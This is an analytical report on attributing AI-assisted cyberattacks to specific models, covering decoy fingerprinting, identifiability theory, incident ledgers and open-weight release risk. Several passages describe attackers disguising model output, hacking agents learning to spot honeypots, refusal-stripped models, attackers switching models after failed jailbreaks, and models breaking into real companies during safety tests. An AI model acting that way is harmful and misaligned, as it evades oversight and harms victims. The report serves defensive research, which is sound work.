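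A filter for unfamiliar writing would help, but only somewhat. Suppose it correctly sets aside 80% of the attackers using unknown models and mistakenly sets aside 20% of those using known ones. The method would then name a model in 620 attacks and be right in 302 of them, or 49%. This filter is roughly as accurate as LLMmap's, but LLMmap could choose which questions to ask. Lugoloobi and colleagues found it much harder to spot unknown models from browsing alone, and for one model their method did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

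Storing templates for more models leaves fewer models unknown, but it also makes the known ones easier to confuse with each other. In the browsing study, the score on one set of tasks fell from 0.97 with two candidate models to 0.78 with 14. An investigator of a real attack would have to consider far more than 14 models.

### Which attackers a decoy catches

The main evaluation included few of the leading proprietary models, because the most capable ones refused the hacking tasks. The researchers could use Claude Opus 5 only through a special programme for cybersecurity work. Testing so few proprietary models leaves a serious gap, because CrowdStrike and Cisco Talos often found Claude and other closed models on attackers' machines. The evaluation also left out open-weight models with their refusals removed, like the ones Acronis found in the BOSSAI network.

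Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested hacking agents with and without an explanation of the known signs of a honeypot. The explanation raised the share of honeypots that agents correctly identified from 19% to 97%, and agents that had it mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Agents without the explanation came across nearly the same signs but did not understand what they meant.

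Those honeypots were common open-source systems whose weaknesses other researchers had already published. The Shibboleth decoys are newer, but their code is now public too. Pasquini and colleagues expect any decoy to lose its value as attackers learn about it, and they plan to keep generating new ones. Even a perfect decoy catches only the attackers who visit it. An attacker targeting a particular hospital won't visit a fake electricity company, so the hospital would need a decoy on its own network.

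### What the model's name leaves open

In these experiments, a name such as "claude-3-5-sonnet" in a server's logs nearly always came from a different model, but an investigator who has never heard of Shibboleth might reasonably report an attack by Claude. The name is also weak evidence of how the model was trained. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that models may use these names because they learned from other models' outputs, or because the names are common in training data. An agent that runs on a DeepSeek model and calls itself Claude therefore does little to support Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek collected Claude's answers for training.

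The model's writing could be more informative in that dispute. If a service secretly forwards requests to Claude, the text that reaches the decoy is Claude's, whatever name appears in the attacker's settings. But a model that has learned from Claude's answers may also have picked up some of its style. Wang and colleagues cite a study, GhostPrint, in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. In theory, no amount of output can settle which model wrote it under some conditions.

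The most important limit for policy is that a fingerprint identifies an open-weight model but not where it ran. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes much the same risk assessment on DeepSeek's servers, another company's servers or the attacker's own computer. Even after a correct identification, several of the six routes remain possible, and it remains unclear whether anyone could have stopped the attack. If the model is proprietary, investigators at least know which developer to ask first.

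Some agents in the Shibboleth experiments put "openrouter/" in front of the model's name, which might indicate that they reached the model through OpenRouter. The researchers ignored the prefix, probably rightly, because the decoy had asked for the name in the form a provider would use, and a model that invents names can also invent a prefix. In a real case it would still be worth asking OpenRouter, since that takes little effort.

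A decoy could also help a host find the right account. If the decoy included a unique string in its replies, the harness would normally pass that string to the model, and a host that keeps prompts could search for it. A match would be far stronger evidence of how the attacker accessed the model than any fingerprint, but a failed search would prove much less, because the attacker might have run the model privately or used a host that doesn't keep prompts.

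## When outputs cannot identify the model in theory

Investigators who use decoys choose from a list of known models and accept some mistakes. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) set a stricter standard, asking whether someone who sees only a model's outputs can be certain of eventually naming the right model. They concluded that in realistic settings this is "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". The final version appeared in *PLOS Complex Systems* in February 2026. The mathematics holds, but the most striking result depends on an assumption about how the outputs reach the investigator that doesn't fit most real attacks.

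### Identification in the limit

The paper uses a framework that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, partly to study how children learn a language by hearing it. A "language" here is a set of strings. A learner has a list of possible languages, sees strings from one of them, and after each string guesses which language it is. Every string in the language eventually appears, in any order. The learner gets no examples of strings outside the language and no feedback on its guesses. It identifies the language in the limit if, whatever the order, every guess is correct from some point on. Cebrian and colleagues treat everything a model could output as its language, and the investigator as the learner.

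Suppose one model can output only the commands "ls" and "whoami", and a larger model can also output "nmap". An investigator who guesses the smaller model until "nmap" appears, and the larger one from then on, will end up right in either case. But if the smaller model is producing the commands, the investigator can never be sure that "nmap" won't come next. So even a positive result in this theory doesn't guarantee that a court or regulator will ever know the guess is correct.

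Dana Angluin proved that identification is possible only if every language has a finite tell-tale set, which distinguishes it from every smaller language that it contains (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025, *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*). The command "nmap" is a tell-tale set for the larger model because it rules out the smaller one.

If the list of models is finite and the investigator considers only which strings each can produce, identification always works. The paper calls this the deterministic case. For any model on the list, only finitely many others can produce some of its strings and nothing else, so its tell-tale set needs just one string for each of them that the other model cannot produce.

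Identification can be impossible when the list of candidate models is infinite. Suppose one model can output any number of x's, and others stop at one x, two x's, three x's and so on. No finite set of strings can rule out every restricted model. If the longest string so far has 50 x's, for example, the model that stops at 50 could have produced it. An investigator who guesses "unrestricted" too early may be wrong and never see evidence of it. One who always guesses the smallest model that fits will keep changing the guess forever if the unrestricted model produced the strings.

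Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates this situation, because anyone can train a model to output only a particular finite set of strings. This is a considerable idealisation, since a fine-tuned model can usually still produce other text. They also show that an infinite list remains a problem when the models assign probabilities to their outputs, because the investigator may not see the strings in an order that reflects those probabilities.

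A shortlist can include the right model even when no method can reliably identify it with a single guess. Charikar and colleagues give an example that, applied to AI models, involves a base model that can output every string and infinitely many altered versions, each unable to output one particular string. No method with one guess can identify all of these. With two guesses, the investigator can put all the strings in a fixed order and always name the base model and the version that lacks the first string not yet seen in the outputs. If there are also versions that lack two strings, the investigator needs three guesses. For some infinite lists of candidate models, no shortlist of any fixed length works.

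### Two models and an arranged sequence

The paper's new result is that identification can fail even with only two models on the list if they are probabilistic. In the example, models A and B can each output any string of one or more x's. The baseline probability of a string of *n* x's is 1/2ⁿ, so each extra x halves it. Model A multiplies this baseline by 3/4 for odd lengths and by 3/2 for even lengths. Model B multiplies it by 5/4 for odd lengths and by 1/2 for even lengths.

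| Output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| xx | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| xxx | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| xxxx | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| All even lengths together | 50% | 16.7% |

Now an adversary chooses the order and shows the investigator x, then xx, then xxx, and so on. This sequence contains every string that A or B can produce, so it meets Gold's rules for both. The investigator sees the same sequence whichever model is used, so any method that settles on A is wrong when the model is B, and vice versa.

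The proof is correct, but the two models differ only in how often they produce each string, and the adversary hides those frequencies. If the strings are instead random outputs from the model, the investigator can tell the models apart by counting the strings of even length. Of 20 strings, about 10 would have even length if the model is A, and about 3.3 if it is B. An investigator who guesses A after seeing seven or more, and B otherwise, would be wrong about 6% of the time when the model is A and 4% when it is B. With 100 strings and a suitable cut-off, the error rate would be well below one in a thousand.

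A is three times as likely as B to produce any given even-length string, but only 0.6 times as likely to produce any given odd-length one. Ten strings of each kind therefore favour A by 3¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

The arranged sequence would also look suspicious, because a string of twenty x's would turn up about once in 700,000 random outputs from A and even less often from B. An investigator who saw every length from one to twenty exactly once could be confident that someone had arranged the strings, but could not tell which model had produced them.

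Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling could reveal the difference in frequencies. They also describe their setting as the most favourable one for defenders, and argue that if attribution fails there, it will surely fail when data are scarce. But although their setting gives the defender unlimited data, it also lets an adversary choose the order, which works against the defender. In their own example, 20 random strings are more informative than an infinite arranged sequence, so failure in their setting doesn't imply failure in real investigations.

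### Random outputs and real attackers

Earlier work on learning languages drew the same distinction. In *Identification of Probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater (2017) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a learner who sees enough independent random samples will almost certainly identify the exact probabilities behind them. They note that negative results often rely on sequences "precisely designed to mislead any putative learner".

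However, Charikar and colleagues show that if a learner knows only which strings each language contains, random samples don't make an unidentifiable list of languages identifiable. The learner also needs some information about the strings' probabilities. For example, Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, use a lower limit on how often each string should occur.

An investigator can download an open-weight model's weights and calculate how likely the model is to write a given text. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) uses these probabilities to test whether a suspect model wrote a collection of code samples. The test generates new samples from the suspect and checks whether both sets contain similar shares of likely and unlikely code. With about 2,000 samples, it distinguished well between models such as DeepSeek-Coder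 and CodeGemma, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers consider the task intractable from samples alone because there are so many possible programs. For a proprietary model, an investigator may need the developer's help to get the probabilities.

An intrusion is a harder case than either the x's or the code samples. Each command depends on what the server returned after the last one, so the commands are not independent. Vitányi and Chater's result for dependent sequences is weaker, because their method finds a process that fits the data but others may fit equally well. The investigator also doesn't know the prompt, which can change a model's style as much as switching models does.

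Attackers can choose which outputs a victim sees, which gives them some of the adversary's power. An attacker using Model A could make its output look exactly like Model B's by discarding four out of every five even-length strings, which is 40% of the output. With a real model, the attacker would need to know how likely the other model was to write each text, which normally means running a copy of that model. The attacker would also have to discard commands that worked. An agent that sends a command every few seconds and reacts to the result leaves little time for this, unless the attacker builds the filtering into the harness.

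An attacker can more easily disguise a model by rewriting its text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify eight models from different families by their answers to ordinary prompts. They succeeded 81% of the time with the original text and 72% after another model had paraphrased all of it. When they also trimmed the opening and closing words and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, they succeeded 56% of the time, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. A real attacker is probably more like the one in this test than like Gold's adversary, though one who trained a model specifically to defeat the classifier might do better.

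### Counting the possible models

The paper's second argument is that there are too many models to check. It counts *C* closed models, *O* open ones and *D* datasets, and assumes that anyone can fine-tune each open model on any one of the datasets. The number of candidates is then

*N* = *C* + *O*(1 + *D*).

The 1 stands for the open model without fine-tuning. The researchers used a Stanford University catalogue, which listed 359 models and 112 datasets in January 2025. If about 265 of the models were open, the formula gives 94 + 265 × 113, or roughly 30,000, which matches the total they report. Allowing up to two datasets for each model raises the total to about 1.7 million.

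They estimate that the smaller count doubles every six months, and that allowing combinations of up to three datasets shortens the doubling time to about 3.4 months. Some of this speed comes from the formula, which multiplies the number of models by the number of datasets. If both numbers double in a year, their product quadruples, which is the same as doubling every six months.

Someone could make these models, but most of the combinations may never exist. But the catalogue covers only a small fraction of the models that do exist. The analyst firm theCUBE Research counted 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026. About 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Models altered more than once accounted for about 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

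An investigator should therefore begin with the widely used models, but cannot exclude the rest. *The ATOM Report* (2026) cautions that downloads are not the same as use. Automated systems download some small models repeatedly, while a large private deployment may involve a single download. The report still finds that downloads follow the same trends as other usage data. But a model that an attacker alters and never uploads would not appear in these figures. Acronis found altered models in the BOSSAI network, which shows that some attackers run private versions.

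Cebrian and colleagues also argue that checking a text against every model would take too much computing, but their own figures suggest that it would be feasible for a single investigation. They calculate that comparing a text of 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) with every catalogued model would take about 1.3 seconds on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. That is an optimistic minimum, but even if the time rose in proportion to the 30,000 variants, it would be under two minutes. Their figure of about 200 years is for checking everything that Americans generate with AI in a year, which isn't necessary to investigate one break-in. A more serious obstacle is that investigators can't run models whose weights they don't have, including most proprietary models and any version that the attacker has kept private.

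### Exact variant or model family

Investigators often need only the original model that someone fine-tuned, not the exact variant. In that case, *D* drops out of the formula and the number of candidates falls from about 30,000 to 359. Investigators can often trace public variants back to their original models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using family trees that link fine-tuned models to the ones they came from.

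A government considering whether developers should publish weights needs to know whether an attack used a descendant of a particular open-weight release, but it matters much less which of the thousands of descendants it was. A platform needs to identify the exact variant if it wants to take down one whose refusals have been stripped out, and a court needs to identify it to decide whether the person who altered it is liable.

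The results on recognising text fit this distinction. When Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models, they identified the right one only 61 to 72% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) asked AI models to name the model that had written a single story, news article or opinion piece, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right company for 59.9% of texts, the right model family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

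But even the model family can be misidentified. Fable 5.2 recognised the company behind nearly all the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It attributed at least 89% of the texts by two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the developers trained these models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. An investigator who made the same mistake would blame a proprietary model for an attack carried out with an open-weight one, and might ask Anthropic for records that never existed. Grouping variants into families makes the list of candidates much shorter, but different families may still write alike.

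### Why fingerprinting can still work

The theorems and the fingerprinting experiments define success differently. Cebrian and colleagues require a guarantee that a method ends up with the right model for every possible sequence of outputs, so a single sequence that defeats the method rules out the guarantee. Researchers testing a fingerprint measure how often it is right about the models and attacks in their experiment. A method that is right about 90% of the time, as the best decoys were when agents declared their names, can still fail the theorems' standard.

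Decoys also have an advantage over Gold's learner because they can elicit an informative string instead of waiting for one. The theorems are not a reason to dismiss the experiments, though the experiments have their own limits.

Some limits remain even with random outputs and unlimited data. Vitányi and Chater point out that no method based on probabilities alone can separate two sources that produce exactly the same probabilities. Two copies of the same weights, run with the same settings and instructions, produce the same probabilities, so a fingerprint can't show which of the many possible machines ran an open-weight model. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running the model server Ollama.

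A record of what each machine produced could settle which model wrote a text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines attribution using a ledger, a complete history of a model's prompts and responses. Under this definition, only text in the ledger should in principle be traceable to the provider, no matter how many other models could have written the same text. But an attacker with a private copy of a model has no reason to keep a ledger.

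## Counting attacks when most models go unnamed

A government considering restrictions on open-weight models would want to know how many attacks involve them, but nobody has a reliable figure. Most reports of attacks don't name the model, and the attacks where investigators can name it are not a representative sample. Investigators are much more likely to identify a model if a host kept the prompts than if the attacker ran it on a machine nobody else has seen.

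### A ledger of 289 attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public ledger of attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. Its creator, the security writer Daniel Miessler, announced it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the ledger listed 289 attacks, 177 of them from 2026. Each entry covers one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described. Most of the entries, 170 of the 289, do not name a model.

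Miessler grades the evidence in each entry. In the 146 confirmed cases, the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attacker used AI and has evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model. In the 110 strong cases, a credible security firm or agency has inferred AI use, for instance from the style of the code. The other 33 are suspected cases, where the evidence is thin or comes from the attacker's boasts.

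The grade applies to the claim that the attacker used AI, not to the identification of the model. Even if all 119 entries with a named model were confirmed, 27 confirmed entries would still have no model name. A confirmed entry can also name a model on weak evidence, which is harder to spot. For example, investigators may have confirmed the use of AI by recovering the attacker's prompts, but taken the model's name from a settings file that pointed to an unreliable reseller.

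Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Wide press coverage adds little evidence about which model was used. For the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI Incident Database lists articles from The Hacker News, The Record, Ars Technica and other outlets. They all covered the same announcement, and only Anthropic had the records that identified Claude.

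The ledger also includes cloned voices and fake video calls, which criminals use to impersonate executives or relatives. These depend on software that generates speech and video, so they should be left out when counting which language models attackers use. Judging by the entries' titles, 15 of the 32 for 2023 and 2024 are voice or video fakes.

The ledger's headline figures do not divide the 119 named models into proprietary and open-weight, but the titles of the early entries allow a partial count. Of the 17 entries left after removing the fakes, eight name ChatGPT and two name Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several developers. The other seven name no model, and none of the 17 names an open-weight model.

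The 17 entries don't show that attackers avoided open-weight models in those years. Five of the eight ChatGPT entries date from February 2024, when OpenAI, which hosts ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft jointly exposed five state-linked groups. That one announcement produced almost a third of all the entries.

Keeping only the cases graded "confirmed" would make the evidence more trustworthy, but it would probably skew the sample even further towards hosted models. Miessler gives that grade to all ten entries that name ChatGPT or Bedrock, but to only two of the seven whose titles name no model. The gap is unsurprising, because a provider's logs count as confirmation and no provider has logs for a private copy.

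### How an even split can look like 80%

The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers carry out 50 attacks with hosted models and 50 with models on their own hardware, and that investigators name the model in 60% of the hosted cases and 15% of the local ones. On average, they will name the model in 30 hosted cases and 7.5 local ones. Hosted models then account for 80% of the named cases (30 of 37.5), although attackers used them in only half of the attacks.

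Under the same assumptions, counts of named models can also hide a change over time. If attackers move towards local models, so that 30 attacks use hosted models and 70 use local ones, investigators will name 18 hosted models and 10.5 local ones. Hosted models would still make up 63% of the named cases, even though 70% of the attacks used local models. The clearest sign of the shift might be that investigators could name the model in fewer attacks overall.

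Attackers could plausibly leave hosted services. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts this will happen if open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

If we knew the right naming rates, we could divide 30 by 0.60 and 7.5 by 0.15 to recover the original 50 hosted and 50 local attacks. But the result depends heavily on the rates. If investigators named 30% of local models instead of 15%, 7.5 named cases would mean 25 local attacks, and the hosted share would be 67%. We can't calculate these rates from the ledger because we don't know how many of the unnamed attacks were of each kind.

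A more cautious method is to calculate the lowest and highest possible hosted shares, assuming nothing about the unnamed cases. Suppose that 90 of the 119 named cases, or 76%, involved hosted models (again an invented figure). If none of the 170 unnamed attacks used a hosted model, the share among all 289 is 90/289, or 31%. If all of them did, it is 260/289, or 90%.

The two extremes are 59 percentage points apart because 59% of the attacks have no named model. Expanding the ledger to 578 attacks with the same proportions would leave the range unchanged.

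Removing voice and video fakes would narrow the range a little. If 60 of the unnamed entries were fakes and none of the named ones were, 229 attacks would remain, and the range would be 39% to 87%.

Even these limits cover only reported attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, and notes that many investigations don't go deep enough to establish whether the attacker used AI.

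### Which attacks come to light

Besides keeping records, hosts can see an attacker preparing, which victims usually cannot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and could describe in enough detail to classify. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Attackers usually develop tools before they touch the victim's systems, so the victim's logs contain no record of that work. If an attacker does it with a private model, there may be nobody who could report it.

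Other biases make open-weight models look more common than they are. Malware that calls a model often contains the model's name, and the two best-known examples, LameHug and PromptLock, both called open-weight models. Exposed servers can reveal private use that no host could have seen, as they did with the BOSSAI network, but they are found by chance and in batches. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups. A find like that can change a small tally considerably even if attackers' behaviour stays the same. It can also add to the count for hosted models, because the applications used to access them leave prompt logs too.

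Hosts that never publish their findings have a similar effect. Attacks through their services remain among the unnamed cases, along with the private ones, so hosted models seem to be used in fewer attacks than they are.

A company's disclosures can also come too late for a count. This happened with accidents during safety tests, in which models broke into real companies' systems, although no criminal was involved. In August 2026, MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests* relayed a tally from a satirical website, Felony Bench. The tally listed eight cases each for Anthropic and OpenAI, one for Meta and none for Google. But Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, as Willison noted when Google confirmed it months later, so the zero was not a sign of better containment. The testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at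 all four companies. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early August the firm would not say whether clients other than the three already known had been affected.

For attacks that use models run on private hardware, the bias towards hosted models is probably the stronger one. Investigators can usually identify a private model only if the attacker makes a mistake, whereas a large host can search its records at any time. But nobody has measured either bias, and a few companies that publish often could easily affect the counts more than both.

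### One attack or a hundred?

A tally also depends on what counts as one attack. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes a hacker who released a group of AI agents on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code.

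This one person's campaign could count as one operation, 100 breaches or 1,200 attempts. Counted by breaches, it would outweigh all 80 operations in the ledger for 2025. Each model's total would also depend heavily on whether the 100 breaches were attributed to DeepSeek, to Claude or to both, and the total cost of the tools doesn't show which model did what. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes a hacking tool that eight AI models put together. If each model gets full credit, that one tool adds eight attacks to a count by model.

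Attackers who try several models in turn also make counting harder. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told Defense One (2026) that hackers tend to start with American models and go to DeepSeek, Qwen or Trae when their jailbreaks fail. The American provider would then have a record of the failed attempt, and the Chinese provider would have a record of the help the attacker received. A count of "attacks using ChatGPT" that included failed attempts would treat refusals as assistance.

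Incident databases can lose these details when they summarise a case. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) has only DeepSeek in the title, but Claude Code and ChatGPT also appear in the explanation underneath. According to another entry, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft. This entry concerns the attacker whose exposed server Unit 42 examined, but that attacker's autonomous DeepSeek attacks compromised nobody. A researcher who relied on the summary would count a successful DeepSeek attack that the original investigation does not support.

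Counts of malicious files are an even poorer guide to the number of attacks. Arctic Wolf Labs, the research arm of a security company, found more than 22,000 files that triggered its rules for detecting AI-related code between February 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) started from 405 samples with some connection to AI, including ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename. Only 12 turned up on customers' computers. Most of the others were prototypes, security tests or fakes that used an AI company's name.

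Seven of those 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which has a single entry in the AI Hacking Incidents ledger. Another sample, a booby-trapped recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42's result is a good reason not to treat the number of samples as the number of victims. But it is weak evidence about attacks in 2026, because the customer data end in June 2025. It also can't reveal attacks in which the attacker used a model from their own machine and left no AI-related file behind.

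Accurate figures are sometimes misreported. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a large annual study of data breaches. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. In *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, turned this into a headline about AI-assisted attacks in 31% of recent breaches. But Verizon's figure also includes breaches in which attackers exploited a flaw without a language model, as they did long before such models existed.

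### What a better count would record

The cheapest improvement would be to grade the model's name separately from the use of AI. A host's transcript that matches the victim's logs would earn the highest grade, and a name that an agent gave to a decoy would earn a much lower one. The access route needs its own field too, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Applied to five cases, such a record would look like this:

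| Case | Evidence of AI use | Model and evidence for it | Access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | The malware calls a model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from the full name in the program | Third-party host, probably with stolen keys |
| Unit 42's attacker | Session logs | DeepSeek for the failed autonomous attacks, from the logs | DeepSeek's own API |
| BOSSAI | The operator's working files | Altered open-weight models for the attacks, found on the operator's machines | Own hardware |
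| Google's zero-day script | Style of the code; Google has high confidence | Unknown; Google does not believe it was Gemini | Unknown |
| Mittwald | Speed only | Unknown | Unknown |

Counting attacks by model would group the first three cases as open-weight attacks, although a host could have cut off access to the model for both LameHug and the attacker Unit 42 described.

Each case record should allow for several models, with what each one did and whether it succeeded. The published figures can then include the share of attacks that involved at least one hosted model and the share that involved at least one private model. These shares may add up to more than 100% because some attacks involve both, but that is better than choosing one model for each attack.

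There should also be a field for the harness, since investigators can sometimes identify it when the model is unknown. Miessler keeps a separate index of 154 open-source hacking harnesses, 14 of which have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups. Linking these harnesses to models would show which attacks might have used either a hosted or a private model.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine threat information from AI developers, cloud companies and others. The exchange would help with attacks spread over several hosts, but it would not produce a representative sample, because it would contain only what members had noticed and were willing to share.

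To estimate how often attackers use each model, someone would have to choose incidents at random and investigate each one equally thoroughly, including the routine ones. Verizon's latest study covered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, so compiling a list long enough to sample from seems feasible. It would be better to sample new breaches as they are reported, while hosts may still have their records.

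Suppose a team picked 200 breaches in this way and found that attackers had used a language model in 80. If the team traced 40 of those to hosted models and 16 to models on private hardware, but couldn't trace the other 24, the hosted share would be between 50% and 80%. That range is 30 points wide, compared with 59 for the ledger, and sampling error would add roughly another ten points at each end.

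These results are invented, and a real team would also miss some attackers whose use of AI left no trace. The team could return to the 24 unsettled cases if a host later found a matching transcript or someone found an attacker's server. The proportion it eventually solved for each access route would be a first estimate of the naming rates, which nobody has today.

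## Deciding whether to release model weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to estimate the harm from attacks that haven't happened yet. Reports of past attacks are a poor guide, because most name no model and those that do probably over-represent hosted models. Better attribution would help, but even a complete list of attacks that used open-weight models would not show how many would have happened if the weights had not been released.

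### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. It is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators traced every damaging attack in a year and found that 40 attackers had privately run the same open-weight model. If the developer had not released the weights, 25 of those attackers might have succeeded with another downloadable model, 7 with a hosted model or ordinary hacking tools, and 8 might have failed. The marginal risk from releasing the weights is then 8 attacks, or 5 if defenders used the same model to stop 3 attacks they would otherwise have missed.

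Attribution provides the figure of 40. Estimating how those attackers would have managed without the model takes judgement, and the best evidence is in details that a count of attacks per model omits. The BOSSAI operator turned to altered open-weight models after commercial models and unaltered open ones had refused, which suggests that this person had no equally good substitute. The attacker whose server Unit 42 found used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so the campaign did not depend on DeepSeek having published any weights. Of these two cases, a developer can therefore learn much about the effect of publishing weights only from BOSSAI.

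Zhang points out that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer that compares its new model with the last open-weight release will usually find only a small increase in attacks. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 5 attacks a year, the total increase is 50. Measuring from a fixed earlier date would capture that total, but the tenth developer would then be blamed for harm it could not have prevented.

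Uplift trials can measure part of the marginal risk directly. Researchers give one group of people a model and compare their results with those of a group without it. Zhang cites a trial in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. That trial measured what language models add to a search engine. For a release decision, the comparison group should already have the best downloadable models, and the difference would probably be much smaller.

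### What tests can show without attribution

Evaluators can test what a new model can do without identifying the model behind a past attack. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models with proprietary ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI chose Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released that June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

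The first part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Of these, 18 needed only a general technical background, 25 suited people with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

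The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The models started with access to the network and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
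|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| "The Last Ones" | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of a full run on the range | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI summarised this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For GLM-5.2, the two ends of the new range come from different kinds of test: 4 months from the narrow tasks and 7 months from the simulated networks. V4-Pro was further behind on "The Last Ones" than the summary implies, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

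AISI treats the simulated intrusions as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

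Safeguards hardly hindered the testing, because V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and AISI then asked again. Price could matter more to attackers. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and someone with private hardware would have different costs. But if CrowdStrike is right that the cost of model use is what limits large AI campaigns, the savings could enable attacks that greater skill alone would not.

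*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as an attacker could. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without saying what the exploit was for.

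By June, a hosted model about as good as GLM-5.2 had been available to anyone with an account for four months. The release mainly added a cheaper version that no company could monitor or switch off. Z.AI could have offered the low price without publishing the weights, so the marginal risk of publishing them comes largely from the loss of company control over how the model is used.

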